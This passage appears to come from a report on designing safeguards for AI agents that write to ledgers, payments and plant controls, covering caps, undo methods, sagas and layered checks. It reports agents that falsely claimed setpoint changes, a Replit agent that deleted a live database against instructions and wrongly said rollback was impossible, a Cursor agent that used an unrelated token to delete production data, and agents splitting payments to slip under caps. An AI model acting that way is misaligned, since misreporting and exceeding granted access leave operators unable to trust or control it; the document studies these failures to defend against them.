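Bithumb's chief executive also admitted that the company had not set up a separate account for promotional payouts. With an account that held only the promotion's budget and couldn't be overdrawn, Bithumb could have lost at most 620,000 won. The accounts-payable office could similarly pay suppliers from an account that holds only the money it expects to need that day.

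South Korea's regulator then inspected the country's five main exchanges. The Financial Services Commission's *Real-Time Balance Reconciliation and Enhanced Internal Control Required for Virtual Asset Exchanges* (2026) reports that three of them compared their ledgers with their actual holdings only once every 24 hours. Exchanges must now make this comparison every five minutes, with an automatic stop if there is a large mismatch. They must also block payouts whose unit or quantity differs from the plan. Blocking such payouts would have done more to prevent Bithumb's error, because more frequent comparisons can't prevent a single enormous write.

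### How agents change the problem

A hard limit acts on the write itself, so it works the same way whether a person, a conventional program or an agent made the mistake. Agents can respond to limits differently, though. An agent that can't pay a $9,000 invoice because of a $5,000 cap might split it into two payments, so the cap should apply to the total for each invoice. Agents' errors may also be harder to catch with limits than these three were, because a language model that misreads an invoice often produces a plausible amount.

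New payment protocols for agents limit an agent's permission to pay. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, introduced in 2025, a user gives permission by signing a digital "mandate". If the user is present, the mandate covers a specific basket of goods at a specific price. If the agent will buy something later, the user signs conditions such as a maximum price and a deadline. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and Stripe introduced the same year, can use a payment token that works for only one seller, up to a set amount and until a set time.

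Transaction and range limits are useful because they don't rely on the agent to enforce them. But a mandate covers only what the user authorised, and an agent with permission to spend $200 on a printer cartridge can still buy one that doesn't fit. A company that issues hundreds of mandates a day also needs a cap on the total they authorise.

### Limits on physical equipment

By 2018, Google was letting an AI system control the cooling in some of its data centres, though it was not a language model. The local control system checked each action the AI proposed against the operators' safety limits, and the operators could take over at any time.

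*Narrow and Deep* (Joo and Kim, 2026) reports a test of language-model agents on a real plant in South Korea that supplies very dry air to a test chamber. Every command passes through the same safety layer, which is ordinary software. The layer checks that the agent may change that setpoint, that the value is within the permitted range, and that no person has recently changed anything on the plant. It then limits the size of each step, the change per hour and the cumulative change, and enforces a waiting time between changes. If the command passes, the layer writes the value, reads it back and records it.

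In 14 live runs, agents tried to raise either the temperature or the humidity. They sent 61 commands to the layer, which refused 25: 15 were for a setpoint the agent wasn't allowed to change, 9 exceeded the cumulative limit and 1 was too large a step. The agents still reached the target range in 12 runs.

The 25 refusals don't mean the layer prevented 25 accidents. Joo and Kim hadn't told the agents which setpoint they could change or what the limits were, so the agents had to find out by trial and error. Some of the refused commands might have been sensible. The check for recent human changes went untested, because nobody else changed anything during the runs.

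The plant's 3 °C cumulative limit on increases to the supply-air setpoint works like a spending cap. Each degree added to the setpoint eventually warms the chamber by 0.15 to 0.2 °C, so even the worst series of commands could warm it by only about 0.5 °C. The chamber responds slowly, and only about 28% of that change would happen in the first hour. But the limit also restricted useful work, because the agents' goal was to warm the chamber by 0.6 °C, with any rise from 0.3 to 0.9 °C counting as success.

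The safety layer can't catch a write that the agent reports but never makes. In at least four runs, the agent reported setpoint changes that hadn't happened. In one of them, it sent no commands for more than three hours while reporting five changes. The layer's own log was accurate, which is a good reason to keep a record that doesn't depend on the agent.

Refusing a command can also be unsafe. A supplier's payment can usually wait until tomorrow, but a chemical reaction continues while the agent looks for a better answer. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) address this with a time limit in *From Detection to Action*. When something in a plant fails, their agents propose a recovery plan, and software tests it in a simulation and checks it against the plant's interlocks and operating limits. If the plan doesn't pass, the agents try again. If they find no acceptable plan in time, a separate safety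 system takes over.

Small language models found valid plans quickly enough for a simulated mixing unit and chemical reactor. Because the study was done entirely in simulation, it can't show how well the checks would work if the simulator were wrong about the real plant. Responding to a fault is close to the kind of safety decision that cybersecurity agencies advise against giving to language models, so a real plant would depend heavily on the fallback.

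## Can a wrong write be undone?

An operator can fully undo a wrong write if the old value still exists, the operator can restore it, and nobody outside the office has seen or used the new one. Most ledger entries meet these conditions on the day the agent makes them. Payments usually can't be fully undone, because the money is already in someone else's account and the office can only ask for it back.

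### Four ways to take back a payment

Suppose two suppliers have similar names, and the agent pays a $1,450 invoice to the wrong one.

A database transaction is a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. The agent's transaction might mark the invoice as paid, deduct the amount from a department's budget and put the payment in a queue for the bank. If a check spots the wrong supplier before the transaction commits (makes its changes permanent), the database discards all three changes. After the commit, it can no longer do so. Keeping the transaction open for longer delays other programs, because the database usually locks the records involved. *Consistency and Correctness in Data-Oriented Workflow Systems* (Stonebraker, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) points out that running a whole workflow as one transaction means holding the locks until the last step finishes.

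A snapshot is a copy of the whole database at one moment. If the wrong payment is the 500th write of the day and a clerk notices it after the 1,500th, restoring last night's snapshot removes the error along with 1,499 other writes. About 300 of the day's writes were payments the bank has already made. The restored ledger shows those invoices as unpaid, so the agent would pay them again unless someone stopped it.

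Waghmare and Sufi tested a small version of this problem, in which an agent edits a file and a colleague then edits it too. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit erased the colleague's work in all eight tests. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's in the four tests where the two edits were in different paragraphs. Where both had changed the same line, the software left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

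An append-only log records every change in order and never erases one. Accountants have long worked this way, correcting a posted entry with a second entry that reverses it. The log shows what the record contained before the agent changed it, so the office can repair one record without touching the other 1,499 writes.

None of this gets the $1,450 back. Recovering it takes a compensating action, in this case a refund from the supplier. Even a successful refund leaves a trace. Enterprise Integration Patterns notes that a reversed bank transaction leaves two transfers on record.

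### Sagas

Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, turned compensation into a general method for long processes. A saga is a sequence of short transactions, T₁ to Tₙ, each of which commits at once and releases its locks. Each has a compensating transaction, C₁, C₂ and so on. If the process has to stop after step j, the system runs the compensations in reverse order:

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁.

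In the office, T₁ might post the invoice to the ledger, T₂ deduct the amount from the department's budget and T₃ pay the supplier. If the bank rejects the payment because the account is closed, the system returns the money to the budget (C₂) and reverses the ledger entry (C₁).

To undo T₂, C₂ has to add $1,450 to the budget, not restore the old figure. If the budget was $20,000, T₂ reduced it to $18,550, and a later $3,000 purchase may have reduced it to $15,550. Restoring $20,000 would erase that purchase, while adding $1,450 gives the correct balance of $17,000. Garcia-Molina and Salem make the same point with airline seats, since other passengers may book between a reservation and its cancellation.

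Some compensations are harder to work out. Stonebraker and colleagues give the example of a 10% pay rise followed by a separate $5 rise. An employee on $1,000 goes to $1,100 and then $1,105. Undoing the first rise should leave a salary of $1,005, but dividing $1,105 by 1.1 gives $1,004.55. The programmer has to write a special rule for such cases.

A saga also starts compensating only when something fails. The payment to the wrong supplier succeeded, so somebody has to discover the mistake first. The compensation can fail too, for example if the supplier has gone bankrupt. Stonebraker and colleagues therefore advise putting any irreversible step last, so that no later failure can require the system to undo it. For the office, this means sending the money only after every ledger step and check has finished.

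### Which actions can be reversed?

Waghmare and Sufi sort agents' actions into five classes. The table applies them to the office.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Looking up a balance |
| R1, restorable | Putting back a saved value | Editing a private draft |
| R2, compensable | A known action at a limited cost | Posting an entry that a second entry can reverse |
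| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Paying a supplier who must agree to a refund |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing works | Emailing a supplier's tax records to a stranger |

An action belongs in R1 only if the old state was saved in full, the agent or its operator can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. A disclosed secret fails the last condition because deleting the email that contained it doesn't erase what the recipient learned. The office can make a leaked password useless by changing it, but it has no similar remedy for a leaked medical history.

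In physical processes, undo fails for a different reason: it restores the stored setting but not the material. An operator can return a reactor's temperature setpoint to its old value in a second, but the batch that overheated in the meantime stays spoiled.

The right reversibility label often depends on circumstances. Waghmare and Sufi give draft labels to 536 tools, and of the 203 that change something, they label 115 irreversible. When one of them reviewed 148 ratings with an AI system's help, only 75 matched the draft exactly, and 67 of the rest were more severe than the draft. People who have thought hard about reversibility can disagree with their own first judgments. This is a reason for some caution about the share of tool calls in Anthropic's sample that Claude judged irreversible, which was 0.8%.

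An operator could block any action that has no good undo path. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested a program that looks for such a path before each change and refuses the change if it finds none. Across six models and three kinds of customer-service work, scores improved in only 8 of the 18 combinations. One of the stronger models, gpt-oss-120B, fell from 0.46 to 0.21 on retail tasks. The scores measure completed work, not prevented harm, so they don't show whether the refusals were worthwhile. They suggest a blanket ban would stop a lot of legitimate work, and in accounts payable it would stop nearly every payment.

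### How the payment method changes the odds

The office's chance of recovering its $1,450 depends on how the agent sent it. These are the usual rules in the United States.

| Method | What the payer can do | Usual time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Card | Dispute the charge through the card issuer | Often 120 days |
| Bank debit, which the supplier collects | Have the bank return it as unauthorised | Two banking days for a business, 60 days for a consumer |
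| Ordinary bank credit on the ACH network | Have the bank send a reversal if the amount or recipient was wrong, or the payment was a duplicate | Five banking days |
| Instant payment | Ask for the money back | No right to a return |

A right to dispute a payment doesn't guarantee a refund. A supplier can contest a card dispute, and an ACH reversal fails if the recipient has already emptied the account. Instant payments on the Federal Reserve's FedNow service or the bank-owned RTP network are final within seconds, and the recipient can refuse to return them. Recipients sometimes refuse to return mistaken payments, as some of Revlon's lenders did after Citibank paid them in error.

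Slower payments also give the office time to notice a mistake. If the agent schedules a payment for the evening, a clerk can cancel it in the afternoon at no cost. The office could sensibly reserve instant payments for suppliers it has paid before.

### Restoring the agent doesn't restore the world

Many agent frameworks, the software packages developers use to build agents, save checkpoints of the agent's conversation and progress. After a crash, the framework returns the agent to the last checkpoint and lets it continue. If the agent made a payment after that checkpoint, the restored agent has no record of it, but the bank is still transferring the money.

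If the agent then pays again, the bank may not recognise the payment as a repeat, because the model writes a new request and may give it a new identifier. The same can happen after a lost reply.

In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with a simulated bank. The agent made the transfer twice in all ten trials in which they restored it to a checkpoint just before the transfer, and in none of the ten runs without a restore. They placed the checkpoint there to expose the problem, so the trials don't show how often this situation arises.

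Zheng and colleagues also surveyed 12 major frameworks and coding assistants, including LangGraph, CrewAI and Claude Code. Users or developers of all 12 had reported problems with the side effects of tool calls, such as duplicate emails or charges. None of the 12 ensured that each action ran exactly once. Google's documentation for its agent framework warns that rewinding a session can't undo effects outside it.

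Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a log, outside the agent, of every irreversible action. After a restore, a small language model would compare each new request with the log. If the request had the same purpose as an earlier one, the software would return the earlier reply without acting again. If the purpose had changed, the software would block the request until someone explicitly started a new branch of work. They haven't built this system, and they acknowledge that the comparing model could make mistakes.

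The accounts-payable office can use a simpler method. Its software can build each identifier from the supplier and invoice number, as suggested earlier for lost replies, and save it outside the agent before sending the payment. A restored agent then produces the same identifier even if it words the request differently.

Stonebraker and colleagues suggest comparing values before and after a write if the service doesn't recognise repeated requests. Suppose an account held $50,000 before a payment and should hold $48,550 after it. If the balance is still $50,000, the software can send the payment again. If it is $48,550, the payment went through. Any other balance means something else has changed the account, and a person may have to investigate.

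### Systems designed to undo an agent's work

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to teams of agents. In its main example, agents book a trip's flights, hotels and trains, and each booking has a matching cancellation. If one booking fails, the system cancels the earlier ones in reverse order. Separate agents check the work, and a store outside the models records what has happened.

Their experiments show why that record is useful. In one problem, friends had to reach a wedding by car, and at 1:00 pm a traffic accident tripled the driving time to and from the airport. DeepSeek R1's new plan had a driver leave for the airport at 1:05, although he had already arrived there at 12:40. Chang and Geng report that SagaLLM handles such disruptions correctly, but they give only case studies of four scheduling problems, with no success rates. The wedding problem also never requires the system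 to cancel a real booking or recover money.

The evidence is better for STRATUS (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which repairs faults in cloud systems. After one agent carries out a repair of up to 20 commands, STRATUS measures the system's condition by counting alerts, broken service commitments and unhealthy machines. If the condition is worse than before, a separate undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the most recent. STRATUS refuses commands that have no undo or replaces them with safer ones, such as moving a file to backup storage instead of deleting it.

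With GPT-4o, an older model, STRATUS solved 9 of 13 test problems. It solved 3 when it could retry but not undo its failed attempts, and 2 when it had only one attempt. So retrying helped mainly because each new attempt started from a clean state. In a second test, STRATUS solved 9 of 18 problems, but in eight problems it took advantage of simulated faults that disappeared when it restarted the affected software, whereas a real configuration error would remain.

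The guarantee that STRATUS won't leave a system worse off depends on how it measures damage. It also assumes that the undo works perfectly and that nothing else changes the system in the meantime. Undoing work automatically is much easier when mistakes are obvious. A payment to the wrong supplier raises no alert and breaks no machine, so a similar system in accounts payable would count the payment as a success and leave it in place.

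### Do agents repair their own errors?

Researchers have paid this question little attention. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, found more research on how agents store and retrieve information than on how they recover from mistakes. Tests of recovery tend to use faults that are easy to notice. *UndoBench* (2026), for example, covers cases where a payment goes through but its confirmation never arrives.

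*SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) used errors that agents had made on their own, such as switching on roaming for the wrong phone line. It saved the state of the records and the conversation just after each of 129 errors. Twelve models then continued from these points with four levels of help, in 5,760 runs in total.

| Help given | GPT-6.1-sol: error corrected | GPT-6.1-sol: full recovery | All 12 models: error corrected | All 12 models: full recovery |
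|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| Told that an error had occurred | 21% | 15% | 2% | 2% |
| Told which action was wrong | 27% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| Given repair guidance | 43% | 27% | 11% | 5% |

GPT-6.1-sol was the best of the 12. A full recovery required the agent to correct the error, damage nothing else and finish the task. If there was a simulated customer, the agent also had to tell them about the error.

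These rates understate the agents' ability to recover, because some errors couldn't be fixed. Of the 129 errors, Dokme and colleagues proved that 15 were impossible to fix, demonstrated a fix for 57, and couldn't establish whether the other 57 were fixable. Even with guidance on what had gone wrong and how to repair it, the best model fully recovered only 54% of the time on the fixable errors that every model attempted.

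Agents often completed the task without repairing the damage. In AppWorld, a simulated set of personal apps, they completed the task in 84 runs but left the original error in place in 40 of them, sometimes including a duplicate payment. An operator who checked only for task completion would have counted all 84 runs as successes. Only the ten open-weight models took this part of the test.

On the customer-service tasks, most models without repair guidance also rarely told the customer about the error. GPT-6.1-sol did so in 74% of its runs, but no other model did so in more than 6%. Repairs didn't always last. In one environment, agents with guidance corrected the error in 84 runs but then undid their correction in 13 of them.

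The agents mostly inherited another model's mistakes, and they might do better or worse with their own. The only closed models tested were OpenAI's. Still, guidance made far more difference than telling an agent it had made a mistake. An office should therefore write and test a repair procedure for each common kind of error in advance, and have someone other than the agent confirm that the repair worked.

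### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from Replit. He had told it to make no more changes, but it deleted a live database with records of about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent then wrongly told him that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began separating the databases that agents use for development from live ones.

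If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have abandoned data that he could restore with Replit's own tools. An agent's claims about what it can undo are no more reliable than its other statements, so an operator should test a restore before anything goes wrong.

In April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, according to the company's founder, Jer Crane. The agent was working on a test system when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the database at the hosting company, Railway. Railway's system deleted the volume's backups along with it.

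PocketOS's newest separate copy of its data was three months old, so the company began rebuilding customers' bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Within days, Railway recovered the data from disaster backups that its customers couldn't access. It also changed its API so that deletions no longer took effect immediately.

The deletion was therefore difficult but possible to undo, and recovery depended on another company's precautions. A backup protects against an agent only if the agent's credentials don't allow it to delete the backup. The accounts-payable office should keep at least one copy of its ledger under a separate account, and its cloud provider should delay deletions by a day or two.

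### The cost of finding out late

A wrong write gets harder to undo over time because later writes depend on it. Suppose correcting an entry takes ten minutes, and two more writes use the wrong record each week. After one week, a clerk has three entries to correct, which takes half an hour. After ten weeks, there are 21, which take three and a half hours. If other writes then use those entries, the work grows even faster.

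Correcting the original error doesn't correct the writes that relied on it. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* describes a method for undoing a transaction without undoing the later ones that relied on it. The method guarantees a consistent database, but not the one that would exist if the error had never happened. For example, the mistaken $1,450 might push the wrong supplier's yearly total past a discount threshold, and the agent might then claim the discount on its next order. If the $1,450 is refunded, the discount stays in place until somebody notices it.

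Some wrong writes can be undone only before a deadline. In the earlier example, reconciliation found most errors after an average of ten working days, but an ACH reversal has to happen within five banking days. Checking payments against the bank statement every day would cost more, but the office would find many errors while it could still reverse them.

Some errors can't be repaired even if they are detected immediately. Dokme and colleagues followed 30 errors step by step and could identify the exact moment when repair became impossible for nine of them. In all nine, that moment was the wrong action itself, so only prevention would have helped. Another 14 were still fixable at the end of the run, and faster detection can help with errors like these.

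Michigan's unemployment agency is an example of how long it can take to correct an error that affects thousands of people. From 2013 to 2015, the agency used MiDAS, a conventional software system, to decide whether people had claimed benefits fraudulently, often with no human review. MiDAS could spread a person's earnings evenly over several weeks, which could make it look as if they had worked while claiming benefits. It sent the person a questionnaire and could treat a missing reply as evidence of fraud. Some questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer checked.

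Each finding of fraud then led to further writes. The agency demanded repayment with penalties of up to four times the benefits, took money from wages and seized tax refunds. When it later reviewed 22,427 of the fully automated findings, it reversed about 93% of them.

Changing a finding in the database was easier than undoing its effects. The state had refunded about $21 million by 2017, but some people had already gone bankrupt. Michigan's Supreme Court did not let those who sued for damages proceed with their case until 2022. The state agreed that year to pay a further $20 million in a settlement, which a court finally approved in January 2024, more than eight years after the automated decisions had stopped.

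## What do the safeguards achieve together?

If safeguards fail independently, a few mediocre ones can reduce the accounts-payable agent's 500 wrong writes a year to about 9. But if a fifth of the errors are invisible to all of them, more than 100 remain, and improving the individual safeguards barely helps.

### Layer of protection analysis

Chemical engineers use layer of protection analysis to assess how well safeguards work together. They estimate how often something goes wrong, multiply that frequency by each safeguard's chance of failing when needed, and compare the result with the tolerable frequency.

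Frederickson (2002), in *The Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) method*, reproduces an example from a draft of IEC 61511, the process-industry standard based on IEC 61508. A reactor loses its cooling water about once in ten years, which could rupture a column and start a fire. Four things each cut the risk tenfold: the control system shuts off the steam, an operator responds to an alarm, the area has few ignition sources, and few people are allowed in. A relief valve cuts it a hundredfold. The frequency is therefore

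0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁷ a year,

or once in ten million years.

To count as an independent layer, a safeguard must reduce the risk at least tenfold, be designed for the specific hazard, work independently of the other layers, be dependable, and be auditable, meaning that staff can test it regularly. If the fault in the reactor example starts in the steam control loop, the control system doesn't count as a layer, because it can't be relied on to correct its own failure. Primatech, a consultancy, warns that people often make mistakes in deciding which safeguards count.

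The draft standard typically assumes that an operator fails to respond correctly to an alarm 10% of the time. The typical figure is 1% for a trained person who isn't under stress and 50% to 100% for a person under stress.

### Does human approval deserve the same credit?

Human approval of an agent's actions doesn't deserve the tenfold risk reduction that engineers credit to an operator's response to an alarm. In the experiments described earlier, people missed between about 40% and 86% of errors, so even the best result reduced errors only by a factor of about 2.5. The highest miss rate is in the range of failure rates for an operator under stress.

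The two jobs are also quite different. An alarm sounds when something is probably wrong, and in the reactor example it runs on a different controller from the one that regulates the steam. An approval request appears for every write, even though nearly all writes are fine, and it often shows only the agent's own account of what it did.

If an invoice doesn't match its purchase order, the office's software could stop the payment and alert a clerk, sending both documents with the mismatch highlighted. The clerk would probably catch far more errors this way, but the office should measure the catch rate with planted errors before assuming it is 90%.

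### From 500 errors to 9, or to 107

Suppose a validator (software that applies fixed rules) catches 80% of wrong writes. A reviewer then catches 14% of the rest, and reconciliation finds 90% of what remains in time to prevent harm. These rates are illustrative, although the reviewer's is close to the result of Anthropic's experiment. The last column shows the results if no layer can detect 20% of the errors and these rates apply to the other 80%.

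| Stage | Errors left if layers are independent | Errors left with a 20% blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Before any safeguard | 500 | 500 |
| After the validator | 100 | 180 |
| After the reviewer | 86 | 169 |
| After reconciliation | 9 | 107 |

The safeguards might share a blind spot, such as an outdated tax rate. If the agent's instructions, the validator's rules and the reviewer's handbook all contain last year's rate, the agent will enter the wrong amount, and the validator and reviewer will accept it. The bank statement will match too, because the company paid that amount.

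Of the 107 remaining errors, 100 are in the blind spot. Halving the blind spot would remove almost 50 errors, while raising the validator's catch rate from 80% to 99% would remove only about 7.

An office can easily overlook this problem when it measures its safeguards. If it tests them by planting only familiar kinds of errors, it will measure catch rates of 80%, 14% and 90% and predict 9 remaining errors. Even if it could measure them on all errors, it would get 64%, 11% and 72%, and multiplying the miss rates would predict only 45 remaining errors, less than half the true number. The office has to measure how many errors get past all the layers together, for example by checking a random sample of finished entries against an independent source.

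The reviewer contributes little in this example. Without the reviewer, 10 errors would remain in the independent case instead of 8.6, because reconciliation would find most of the 14 errors the reviewer catches. At $2 a review, the office would spend about $1 million a year to prevent 1.4 errors.

### Common-cause failure and the beta factor

When several safeguards fail for the same reason, engineers call it a common-cause failure. The most widely used way to estimate its effect is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975, according to Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*. The beta factor, β, is the share of a component's failures that have a cause in common with the other components. If two similar checks each miss a fraction q of errors, the chance that both miss an error is roughly

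[(1 − β)q]² + βq.

If two independent checks each miss 10% of errors, both miss 1%. If some of their misses have a common cause, both miss about 1.8% when β is 10% and about 2.6% when β is 20%. Adding more checks of the same kind can't reduce the share that all of them miss below βq, which is 1% when β is 10%, because the model assumes that a common cause makes them all fail. The model is less suitable for the office's three safeguards, whose miss rates differ greatly, so the table above counts the blind spot directly.

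Engineers have often underestimated β. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and recommended values between 11% and 20% for valves, detectors and similar equipment. An earlier handbook gave 5% to 7%, and the checklist in IEC 61508 gives at most 10% for this kind of equipment. In certain equipment groups, some installations had no common-cause failures and others had a great many, so local data are much more useful than an average.

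Software has the same problem. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, programs written independently by different people failed on the same inputs far more often than would be expected by chance. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a recent replication that also found substantial common-mode failure among 48 programs written by coding agents using 23 models.

In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) apply the beta factor to AI auditors. Adding more auditors that use the same model as the agent they check can't reveal faults that the shared model causes them all to miss. The paper's main calculation assumes that 90% of a same-family auditor's misses have a shared cause. Ghanem and Al-Bander also note that reviewers with nothing in common still tend to miss the same difficult cases.

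Some direct evidence shows that AI judges share blind spots. In Kohli's test, all nine models were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never have happened if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family didn't eliminate the shared errors.

Later checks also face errors that are harder to catch, because earlier checks have already removed the easy ones. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, calculates the effect for a case where half of all answers start out wrong and each check catches 70% of errors on average. If the checks were independent, 0.24% of the answers that passed five of them would be wrong. With a correlation of 0.3 between checks, 4.7% would be wrong, about 20 times the share.

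### Safeguards measured in combination

Few studies measure safeguards together, but two recent ones suggest that different kinds of check work much better than several of the same kind.

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested a set of 174 fixed rules and four AI judges on 1,119 proposed agent actions, 560 of which should have been blocked.

| Combination | Misses of each alone | Joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
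|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two AI judges | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Only seven actions got past both the rules and the judge, too few to prove that their errors are independent. The rules missed 53% of dangerous actions in a separate set of mostly cloud and infrastructure tasks, which they weren't designed for. A safeguard's own catch rate is a poor guide to what it adds to other safeguards. Adding rules for cloud tasks improved the rules' own score but didn't help the combined system, because the judges already caught nearly all the additional actions that the new rules flagged.

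One of Yang's judges sent 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a person instead of blocking them. Its miss rate is 1.4% if the person stops all 47, about 8.7% if the person stops 14% of them, and 9.8% if the person stops none. Many designs pass uncertain cases to a human and count them as safe, which can make a system look several times better than it is.

*Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the benefit of a second model with that of a second source of data. Two small models had to approve each proposed change, and the researchers deliberately made some data outdated.

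| | Both checks use the same source | One check uses an independent source |
|---|---|---|
| Same model twice | 74.2% of unsafe changes approved | 33.3% |
| Two different models | 62.9% | 22.9% |

The second source helped far more than the second model. This suggests that an accounts-payable office would gain more from checking an invoice against the warehouse's own delivery record than from asking another model to reread the invoice. But in a separate test on financial documents, the independent source didn't help, because the small models checking the answers were bad at judging them.

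Zheng and colleagues also tested what happens when another program changes a record between the last check and the write. In 36 trials, every method that relied only on earlier checks by models made the same 12 unsafe changes. When the database tested all the conditions as part of the write, it made no unsafe changes in 216 trials. This works only for conditions that a database can test, such as whether an invoice is already paid.

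### Do safeguards weaken each other?

A good validator can make the reviewer's job harder. It removes 400 of the 500 wrong writes, which lowers the error rate among the remaining writes from 0.1% to about 0.02%, and people tend to miss more errors when errors are rarer. Reviewers may also look less carefully at an entry when they know that software has already checked it. The size of these effects for ledger entries is unknown. In the running example they would matter little, because the reviewer catches few errors anyway. If the catch rate fell from 14% to 5%, fewer than one extra error a year would remain in the independent case.

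Radpour's argument for judging people and AI together is a good answer to the worry that a machine check does more harm than good. In the earlier laboratory example, the researcher alone misses 20% of hazards and the assistant misses 30%. If the researcher acts on every correct warning, the pair misses fewer hazards than the researcher alone as long as the researcher catches more than a third of those the assistant misses. This would be true even if the researcher became considerably less careful. Radpour acknowledges that the most dangerous situation is when people accept the AI's mistakes uncritically.

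But the pair should also do better than the AI alone, or the person's time is wasted. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier would have stopped 800 dangerous commands that human approval missed, while human approval would have stopped only six that the classifier missed. These results strongly support using the classifier, but only weakly support asking people to approve every command.

In a rougher comparison, Wang and colleagues used an AI annotator to assess their 95 failed runs. By its assessment, an independent judge reading the unused evidence could have caught the error in 74% of runs, and human review in 33%. Nobody reran the agents with these safeguards in place, so the figures are only suggestive.

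### Matching safeguards to writes

Multiplying miss rates makes sense only for safeguards that can catch the same error. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes layers that each check something different, such as whether a robot's plan is authorised and whether its movements are safe. All the layers must work, so three layers that are each 99% reliable guarantee only 97% reliability overall. Similarly, in an office, a rule that checks amounts won't catch wrong bank details if the phone call meant to check them fails.

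The table below uses the earlier annual limits and an error rate of 0.1% for every kind of write. For ledger entries and payments, it assumes the same 20% blind spot, a validator that catches 80% of visible errors, and reconciliation that finds 90% of the rest in time. The instant-payment row assumes the office sends all 100,000 payments as instant payments. It leaves out reconciliation, which would find errors only after the money could no longer be recovered.

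For changes to bank details, the calculation includes no risk reduction from the validator or reconciliation, because a forged request can pass both. The setpoint row assumes that the agent makes one write a minute and that one in 1,000 wrong setpoints is dangerous. It leaves out emergencies with other causes, which a full analysis would include.

None of the rows relies on routine approval. A reviewer who caught 14% of the remaining errors would reduce wrong ordinary payments only from 22 to 19 a year, which is still almost twice the limit.

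| Write | Severity and reversibility | Safeguards | Calculation (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger entry | Low; a second entry can reverse it | Validator and reconciliation | 398 errors fall to 86, within the limit of 400 |
| Ordinary payment | Medium; the bank can attempt a reversal within five banking days | Validator, daily reconciliation and a check against a separate source | 100 errors fall to 22; the separate check must catch 54% of these to meet the limit of 10 |
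| Instant payment | Medium; the recipient can refuse to return it | Validator and a stronger separate check, both before sending | 100 errors fall to 36; the separate check must catch 72% of these to meet the limit of 10 |
| Change to bank details | High; later payments may be unrecoverable | A call to the supplier on a known number before the change, plus a cap on early payments | 2 errors; the call must catch 95% to meet the limit of 0.1 |
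| Reactor setpoint | Catastrophic; an explosion is irreversible | Software limits and a separate shutdown system | 0.53 dangerous errors fall to 0.053 if the limits stop 90%; the shutdown system can then fail in at most 0.38% of emergencies to meet the limit of 0.0002 |
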